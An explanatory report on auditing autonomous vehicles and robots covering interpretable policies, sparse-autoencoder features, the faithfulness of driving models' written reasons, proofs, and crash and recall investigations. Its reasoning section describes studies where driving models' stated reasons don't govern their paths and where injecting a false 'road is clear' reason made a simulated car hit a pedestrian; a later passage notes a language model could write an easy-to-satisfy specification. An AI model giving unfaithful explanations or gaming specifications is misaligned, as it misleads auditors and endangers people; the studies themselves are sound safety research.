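A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each situation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a network's policy into a decision tree. A tree for the braking decision might first test whether the pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, then whether the car is going faster than 8 m/s, and so on until it reaches an action. VIPER lets the tree control the machine, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree encounters, and trains a new tree on those records. The new tree therefore gets examples of how to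 recover from the earlier tree's mistakes.

VIPER also makes the tree concentrate on situations where a wrong action is costly. It gives each situation $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total future score after action $a$. Suppose the estimates for the braking options range from −3 to −1 when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, and from −104 to −4 at 10 metres. The weights are 2 and 100, so the tree will match the network closely at 10 metres even if that means more errors at 60.

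The trees performed as well as the original networks at the video game Pong and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues also proved that one tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong. But these tasks have only a few inputs, and a tree can become unreadable even when the underlying rule is simple. Autoware's braking distance rises from 2 to about 89 metres as the car's speed goes from 0 to 20 m/s. The formula for this curve fits on one line, but a tree that compares one number at a time has to approximate it in steps, and would need 44 of them to stay within a metre of it.

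*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by searching for a short program whose actions were close to those of a trained network. The programs could combine if-then rules with standard feedback controllers. In a car-racing simulator, they drove more slowly than the network but steered more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks.

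A third approach was to keep the network but make it very small. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues kept a car in its lane with 19 control neurons and 253 connections. An auditor can plot each neuron's activity as the car enters a bend. But the control neurons received 32 features that a much larger image-processing network extracted from the camera image. If that larger network mistakes a crack in the road for a lane marking, the auditor will see the control neurons responding as they should to a false input.

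Later researchers developed all three ideas. SYMPOL, a method from 2024, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, which avoids the performance lost in copying a network. Chahine and colleagues (2023) used related small networks to fly drones towards a target from camera images, and mainly tested how well the networks worked in new surroundings. Researchers now mostly use language models to search for programs. All these methods suit low-level control, limits and fallback controllers, where another component has already reduced the scene to a few numbers, but they don't make perception readable.

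### Features inside large networks

Since about 2023, much of the research has gone into finding readable features in large networks that already exist. Single units are rarely informative, because a network represents more quantities than it has units and spreads each one over many of them. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's internal activity, tries to separate these quantities. It rebuilds the list of numbers $x$ at one layer from a dictionary of directions $u_i$:

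$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is zero or positive and measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $b$ is a constant. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises explanations that use many features.

Suppose a layer has two units with values (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild the values with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can rebuild them alone with a strength of 5, so the autoencoder uses the third. If this direction is active whenever a pedestrian is near the kerb, researchers might name it "pedestrian at kerb".

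In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a planner that drives from one camera. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which the team matched to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups identified the car's intended route with 98.3% accuracy, but the planner receives that route as an input, which makes the result less impressive. Most scenes were also straight, so guessing "straight" every time would have been right for 78% to 89% of them. This range follows from the overall accuracy and the accuracy for each route, which was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

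Other results from the same study are better evidence. When the researchers edited a photograph to change a traffic light or add a stop sign, specific features responded. When they turned a single feature up or down, the planned path changed steadily in the expected direction, for example towards harder braking. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the route and the car's past motion. The remaining two-thirds or so came from the route and past motion alone, so an auditor would want to know whether the planner sometimes brakes because the car was already slowing down.

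In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) traced features to specific outputs, such as a planner's scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each score changed. Suppressing features that they linked to errors improved driving scores without retraining. Suppressing a feature is more like repairing written code than retraining is, because the engineer changes one identified part. But the feature may also be active in situations where it helps, so the engineer would still have to retest the planner.

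The most careful test of feature names comes from robot arms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and kept the name only if this also held in recordings not used for naming. They then held individual features at a high value while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same strength had no such effect.

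An auditor can use these features to tell apart failures that look identical from outside. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues classify the failure as a decision to close too early. Their alarm distinguished failing from successful attempts about as well as one that used all the raw activity, and raised half as many false alarms on one of the models.

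An earlier study of robot models by Swann and colleagues was more pessimistic. It found that at most one feature in ten was general, and that the rest responded to a few memorised episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attributed this to the study's method, which averaged each frame's activity into one list and relied on people to name the features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can complete a task without having learned clean, general concepts, so its model may contain none.

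An active feature with a well-tested name is useful evidence that the named thing is present, but an inactive feature is only weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose "pedestrian at kerb" is active in 100 frames and a pedestrian is there in 95 of them, so the name is 95% precise. If the full recording has 1,000 frames with a pedestrian at the kerb, the feature was inactive in 905 of them, and other features may have represented those pedestrians. Holding a feature at an unusually high value can show that it is able to move the arm or the car, but not that it did so on the day of the accident. An auditor can therefore use features to find a fault and test an explanation for it, but not to certify that a network has no other faults.

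### Reasons that a model writes out

Nvidia's Alpamayo writes a sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," before it outputs a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lists safety checks during driving and readable explanations among the benefits of writing out reasons, and reports that reinforcement learning made the reasons 37% more consistent with the actions.

A sentence can be consistent with an action without having caused it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the camera images, the car's past motion and the sentence. The car could therefore stop because of the images, while the sentence merely describes the stop. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional"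 if it improves the driving and "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually chose the action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons a driving model writes affect the path it produces, which an auditor would want to know. They had four models write their reasons, then either edited the text to change the decision, for instance from nudging left to nudging right, or deleted it, and had each model produce a new path from the same images. Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they also reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the resulting shift.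 For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |

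Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. That is still about 2 metres by the end of the path, which could be the difference between stopping before a crossing and stopping on it. Deleting the reason had almost no effect beyond that of rewording it. So a false reason can mislead this model, but the model drives much the same with no reason at all. AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. (ORION drove through a different set of scenes from the others.)

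Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, slightly less than half. Alpamayo's result may be partly an artefact of the test, which considered only the side on which the path ended. A slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right would probably count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's result doesn't prove that its stated decisions are faithful either, because editing them had so little effect. Its words and its path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions.

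Uber researchers reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They drove it along an empty road in the CARLA simulator and repeatedly inserted a false reason saying a car was in the way. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. They then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the message that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the message. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. Even with the message, it stopped every time for a car blocking the lane.

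Differences in method and training help reconcile the two studies. Manalu and colleagues changed the reason for one planning step, whereas the Uber team repeated the false reason at every step, so small effects accumulated. In addition, Alpamayo was trained on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that the simulator's unfamiliar images made it rely more on the text. They describe their figures as upper bounds. Both teams agree that the meaning of the text hardly affects ORION. When the Uber researchers shuffled the words of a reason that had slowed ORION down, the resulting nonsense had the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much.

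Weaker tests support the same conclusion. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found little difference in planning scores. Removing the car's own speed, history and route lowered the scores sharply. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car. They found no correlation between correct answers and accurate paths, though a sample that small could miss a fairly strong one. They also found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged in the one scene they tested.

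A written reason can still be useful as an alarm when the car's path doesn't match it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because they included something the cameras didn't show, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Even a perfect detector of mismatches would therefore have missed two of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 alarms about safe ones. People also had to remove the unreliable reasons first, which a car would have to do by itself.

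*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a similar association. When sensor disturbances changed Alpamayo-R1's stated reason, its path shifted 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. Strong disturbances probably change both, so a change in the stated reason could serve as a warning even if the reason doesn't influence the path.

Making the reasons more faithful adds a risk. If the sentence controls the car, a hallucinated "road is clear" becomes dangerous, as it was for the pedestrian at the kerb. If it doesn't, the car can still drive safely when the sentence is false, but the auditor can't rely on the sentence to explain what the car did, even when it describes the scene correctly. For now, an auditor should treat the sentence as one more output to test, and accept it as the cause of an action only after an experiment on that model and that kind of scene.

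### The same test applied to written code

Code passes part of this test automatically, because the program an auditor reads is the one that determines the machine's behaviour, provided that the compiler is correct and the vehicle runs that version. Comments, variable names and manuals are explanations in words, so they can be wrong in the same way as Alpamayo's sentences.

Autoware's emergency braking module shows that accurate code can still mislead. Suppose an auditor raises its safety margin from 2 to 10 metres. At 50 km/h, the formula's braking distance for a standing pedestrian grows from 48 to 56 metres, but the car still brakes at about 21 metres because the module doesn't search the road beyond that point. The safety margin doesn't control when the car brakes in this case, just as an edited reason can leave the path unchanged. With code, however, the auditor can keep reading and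 find the setting that controls the braking.

That search gets harder as programs grow. With 100 adjustable settings, 4,950 pairs might interact like this. At 200 lines an hour, reading the 300,000 lines that Tesla removed would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, and by the end the reader would have forgotten much of the beginning. Poor structure makes the search harder still. If any part of a program can change a shared variable, an auditor who wants to know why the car braked has to consider every part that writes to that variable. Although a planner like this is written in explicit code, its auditors may in practice have to test it from outside, as they would a neural network.

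### The cost of proof

A proof can replace much of the reading, because the auditor needs to understand the proved statement and can leave the code to a program that checks the proof. The classic example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that allocates a computer's memory and processor time. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its C code does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, the proof was about 200,000, and the work took some 20 person-years. At the same rate, proving 300,000 lines of code would take about 690 person-years, and a large planner would probably be harder to prove correct than a kernel built with proof in mind.

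Language models could make proofs much less work to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they are ideal for the job. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported an early trial in which Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

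What an auditor gains from a proof depends on what it covers. Suppose a language model proves that a controller's code can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result would be narrower than the one for seL4, because it would leave out larger inputs and wouldn't show that the program computes the right answer. A braking function that always returned zero would never cause a memory error. Such proofs could still rule out some failures, such as a memory error that crashes a fallback controller when it has to take over. To prove that the car brakes for a pedestrian at a given position, someone has to write that requirement, along with the assumptions about speed, road surface and sensors.

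The auditor therefore focuses on the specification rather than the code. If a language model also writes the specification, it may produce one that is easy to satisfy. For example, a theorem might state only that the car stops in time whenever the road is dry and the pedestrian stands still. The checker will accept a valid proof of this theorem, and only a person who reads the theorem will notice the missing cases.

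### Controllers that a language model writes

A language model can also write the controller. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one to turn instructions into short robot programs that called existing functions for detecting objects and moving the arm. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) did the same for driving instructions such as overtaking the car ahead. Developers can also run the model's controller in a simulator, return the results to the model for another attempt, and repeat. This is program search with a much better source of candidate programs.

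When a language model writes a car's control code, its ability to do so comes from training, but the code itself is explicit. Once the code is fixed, the model's weights no longer affect the car. An auditor can read the code, trace it to requirements, measure its test coverage and change one line, just as if a person had written it. By the definitions used here, the code is a written component as long as people can read it. Generating 50,000 tangled lines would not make the system easier to audit. The code also does not qualify if the model keeps writing more of it while the car is driving, because the auditor then has no finished program to examine and the language model is itself part of the controller.

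The origin of the code still matters in one respect, because a model that writes the controller, the tests and the specification can make the same omission in all three. Having a separate author, human or machine, write the specification reduces that risk, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that it doesn't remove it.

One of the main arguments for learned components has been that writing rules by hand takes too much work. If code and proofs took less work to produce, this argument would be weaker, most clearly for low-level control, limits, fallback controllers and mode switching, where people can state what they want and a network adds little. Recognising a pedestrian would still be hard to code by hand, because the obstacle there is the lack of a stated requirement for the code to meet.

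It is still unclear whether a planner written in code can match a learned one. A language model could write thousands of rules for puddles, geese and double-parked vans, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the rules against one another, and the program could grow until nobody can follow it. The strongest code-based planner in the nuPlan comparisons was written by people in 2023. A fairer test would be to give a language model as much computation as Xiaomi used for DriveRL, let it revise a written planner in simulation, and then compare the two planners' scores and how long an auditor takes to find a planted fault in each.

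## What accident and recall investigations found at fault

After a crash, investigators can demand the recordings, question the engineers and reconstruct what each part of the system did. Explicit design decisions contributed to the harm in the three best-documented cases, one involving an airliner and two self-driving cars. These cases mainly concern prediction, limits and checks, and fallback.

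### MCAS: code that met a bad requirement

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing countered this with a hand-written function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

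The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. MCAS could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots used their trim switches to tilt it back, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down over and over.

This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Indonesia's investigators established the cause of the first crash from the flight data recorder, which showed that the left sensor had read about 21 degrees higher than the right and that the tail had repeatedly moved without a command from the pilots. They concluded that the left sensor, a replacement part, was miscalibrated. They could then match the tail's movements to the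 documented conditions for MCAS to activate.

The code did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented either crash. The mistakes were in the specification and the safety assessment behind it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the failed sensor also set off several other cockpit warnings.

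Boeing's revised version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down software, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in November 2020. Engineers can test each change separately, for example by feeding a false reading to one sensor input. The comparison can't detect a fault if both sensors fail in the same way.

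### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

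| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The frequent changes of classification did so much damage because the prediction software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. Suppose a person is 4 metres to the side of the car's path and, half a second later, 3.3 metres. The two positions give a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, so the person will reach the path in about 2.4 seconds. If the classification changes between the two measurements, the software has only the second position and can't calculate a speed.

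Other rules compensated poorly for this gap. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually follow the lane. It could have predicted that the pedestrian would cross away from a crossing only after continually classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The NTSB did not specify whether Uber's classifier was learned. Such classifiers usually are, so a learned component may well have started the failure. But avoiding the pedestrian did not require identifying her, because her successive positions would have been enough to show that she was moving towards the car's lane.

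Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing braking by more than 5 m/s² per second, the software withheld braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, the same concern that shaped the F-16's ground-avoidance system. If the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

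The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, plus the distance it covered while the brakes built up force. The limits therefore affected the outcome at least as much as the delay did.

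An independent safety check helps only if developers can make it work alongside the main system. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

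The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Investigators could separate these causes because Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data and the system's decisions. They checked the playback's record of the car's motion against data from Volvo's modules.

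After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available in autonomous mode. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car would have been about 80 metres away at that point and could have stopped with gentle braking of 2.5 m/s². This is good evidence that the changes fixed the failure in Tempe, but it comes from Uber and covers only one scene. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times before the crash.

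### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. While trying to pull over, it dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent analysed the car's recordings and found that the system had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and then pulled over, as it was programmed to do. The woman's legs were in view of one camera, but the system did not track her correctly. The car stopped because the system misclassified a spinning wheel as a vehicle fault, not because it had detected her.

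At least two parts were involved. Perception lost track of the woman, and the fallback chose a manoeuvre that is safe only if nobody is under the car. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane. A proof that the car would reach the kerb could have been valid, but it would have had to assume that the area under and around the car was clear. Public accounts don't establish whether the collision classifier was learned, but the designers explicitly chose to make the car pull over after one type of collision and stay put after another.

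Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, testing the repair on public roads would therefore take at least 30 million miles, so engineers have to rely on simulation and staged collisions with dummies.

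The investigation also depended on Cruise to report the crash honestly. The company's first written report to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, left out the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report.

### Tesla's rolling stop, written and then learned

Tesla's software has slowed down at stop signs without fully stopping, as many drivers do, first because of a hand-written feature and later because of a neural network that had learned from drivers.

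Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes the written feature in full. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if all seven of these conditions held:

- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
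- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car was supposed to stop completely if any condition was not met. The conditions about cars, pedestrians and visibility depended on perception, so the feature's safety was limited by the car's ability to detect, for example, a cyclist.

Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020. NHTSA met the company twice in January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of no collisions or injuries. According to Claims Journal (2022), Elon Musk insisted that there were "no safety issues" and that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph. The recall filing gave a limit almost three times as high. Regulators could read that limit directly and did not have to measure it.

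Tesla disabled the feature in a firmware update and promised owners, in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that later releases would not contain it. An engineer can confirm such a repair by checking that no path through the code reaches the feature, then running a few tests in which all seven conditions hold.

This confirms that the feature is gone, but not that the car always stops. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and the recall notice again listed failing to come to a complete stop among the faults, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla had not yet released version 12, which replaced its hand-written city planner with a neural network, so some other part of the older system could evidently produce the same behaviour.

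When Musk demonstrated version 12 in August 2023, the car rolled through a stop. Nobody had written a feature for this; the network had learned to do it from human drivers. Because no written rule set the conditions or speed limit for rolling stops, engineers would have had to measure the car's behaviour at many junctions to find out when it rolled and how fast.

Tesla had to retrain the network to make complete stops. Suppose only two of every 100 recorded stops are complete. Developers could count each complete stop 49 times, so that complete and rolling stops have equal influence on training, or they could discard the rolling stops. With either method, the network might learn to stop fully for traffic but still roll through an empty junction, because many of the complete stops probably happened when another car was crossing. Developers would also need to check that the new training had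 not made the car hesitate in places without a stop sign.

Engineers then have to confirm the repair statistically. If the car comes to a full stop at all 3,000 stop signs in a test, its true rate of rolling stops could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet ten stop signs a day would average ten rolling stops daily. The result also applies only to the version that engineers tested.

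Tesla could instead have added a hand-written check around the network that required the measured speed to reach zero before the stop line. Engineers could verify the check by reading it, although the car would still need to detect the sign and the line. For a rule as precise as a complete stop, this seems a better fix than more training alone.

### Red lights, low sun and Tesla's unanswered questions

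In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas equipped with FSD, a group of about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Drivers reported that cars ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or went straight from turn-only lanes. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation.

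In at least some cases, the car appeared to stop at the red light and then drive into the junction. NHTSA's opening document names no faulty component, though Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators concluded this was a planning error. The car could have detected the red light and proceeded anyway, which would be a planning error, or it could have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, which would be a perception error. In a network trained end to end, the two may not be separable.

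Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but did not describe the action. Correcting a map may have fixed the fault only at that junction. Retraining the network on similar junctions may have fixed it more widely, but a successful test in Joppa would not prove that it had.

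In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could settle such questions. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the system classified signals and signs, any conflict with the map, and the planned response. The NTSB used much the same data to reconstruct the crash in Tempe. NHTSA also asked about the failure mechanism and every relevant software change, but Tesla may request confidential treatment for its answers.

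In January 2026 Tesla told the agency that keyword searches for incidents had left 8,313 records to review by hand, according to an extension record from NHTSA (2026). Sina reported in September 2026 that the investigation was still at the preliminary stage and had not led to a recall.

After Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to notice when glare, dust or something else impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, in which this system failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated version might have affected three of the nine.

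The component at fault here is a runtime check, and NHTSA did not specify whether it is learned or written. Perception also failed. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A better warning might have let the driver intervene, but it would not have fixed that perception error. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

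Reports on newer cases contain even less technical detail. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) describes a fatal crash in Texas, after which the driver told deputies that an automated driving system was on. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency had four incidents on file, none involving a crash or injury, and had not yet decided whether to investigate.

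### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could pass such buses after slowing or stopping. It told NHTSA that it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions in the recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...*.

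In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, but the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents...* (2026).

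The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the fault, but it may still have reduced their rate. For example, if there were ten incidents in 2 million miles before the update and 15 in 20 million miles afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 5 per million miles to 0.75, even though the number of incidents rose. NHTSA would need the mileage near school buses to calculate the change. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

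Nobody has publicly identified the faulty component. A car that slows or stops has probably detected something, so the error may lie in deciding when to drive on. But the car may also have stopped detecting the stop arm or misclassified the bus as one that was only letting passengers off. Waymo says its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic laws. If that layer was active in these cases, it lacked either a suitable rule or the information to apply one. Recognising a stop arm from every angle and in every kind of light is harder than writing a rule to stay stopped while the arm is out.

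Waymo gave more detail about two earlier recalls. After two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in December 2023, the company said its software had wrongly predicted the movement of the truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. After a car hit a telephone pole in 2024, Waymo said the software had given the pole too low a damage score. It corrected the score and updated its map. Correcting the score looks much like changing a number in a hand-written component, although Waymo did not publish enough to establish how the software calculated it.

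### Why the cases can't be counted against each other

These cases do not show that written logic causes more harm than learned components, because faults in written logic are easier to identify. Investigators can usually name a faulty rule once they have read it, but a fault spread across a network's weights may be recorded only as "the car ran a red light". Suppose each type of component causes 50 serious crashes, and investigators identify the faulty part in 40 of the written cases but only ten of the learned ones. A list of solved cases would then contain four times as many written faults as learned ones.

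The age of these cases also biases the findings. MCAS and Uber's test car come from a period when engineers wrote most of the decision-making logic in such systems, so there was more hand-written logic to fail. Investigations of newer, mostly learned systems are often still open.

Investigators also choose cases because someone was hurt or a violation was visible. They rarely examine the millions of times a sensor comparison or a learned detector prevented a crash. The cases can therefore show how a component fails, but not how often it fails compared with an alternative. Even the number of failures is uncertain because some reports are missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

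The public has even less access. In their letter to the agency, the senators quoted by Senator Markey's office complained of "dangerous gaps" in its data on automated driving. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on, but the federal records are redacted. Without seeing the system's classifications and planned actions, an outsider can't tell whether the car failed to detect the danger, predicted it wrongly, or detected it and drove on.

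## What regulators and standards bodies accept

Aviation authorities must decide whether a component is safe enough before it carries passengers, so their rules show what evidence experienced engineers will accept. European and American authorities are starting with learned components in less critical functions, and neither has an agreed method for approving them in the most critical ones. Road-vehicle regulators concentrate on how the complete vehicle performs.

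### The assurance levels

Aircraft designers assign each function an assurance level based on what could happen if it failed. The level does not depend on how the function is built, so a neural network and a hand-written program that do the same job start at the same level.

Certification guidance for large aeroplanes also sets a rough limit on how often each class of failure may occur. The table combines those limits with the $3/n$ rule. Its last column gives the position that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took in a March 2024 concept paper on networks trained with labelled examples (supervised learning).

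| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Rough limit per flight hour | Failure-free test hours needed | EASA's position on supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Not accepted initially |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not accepted initially |
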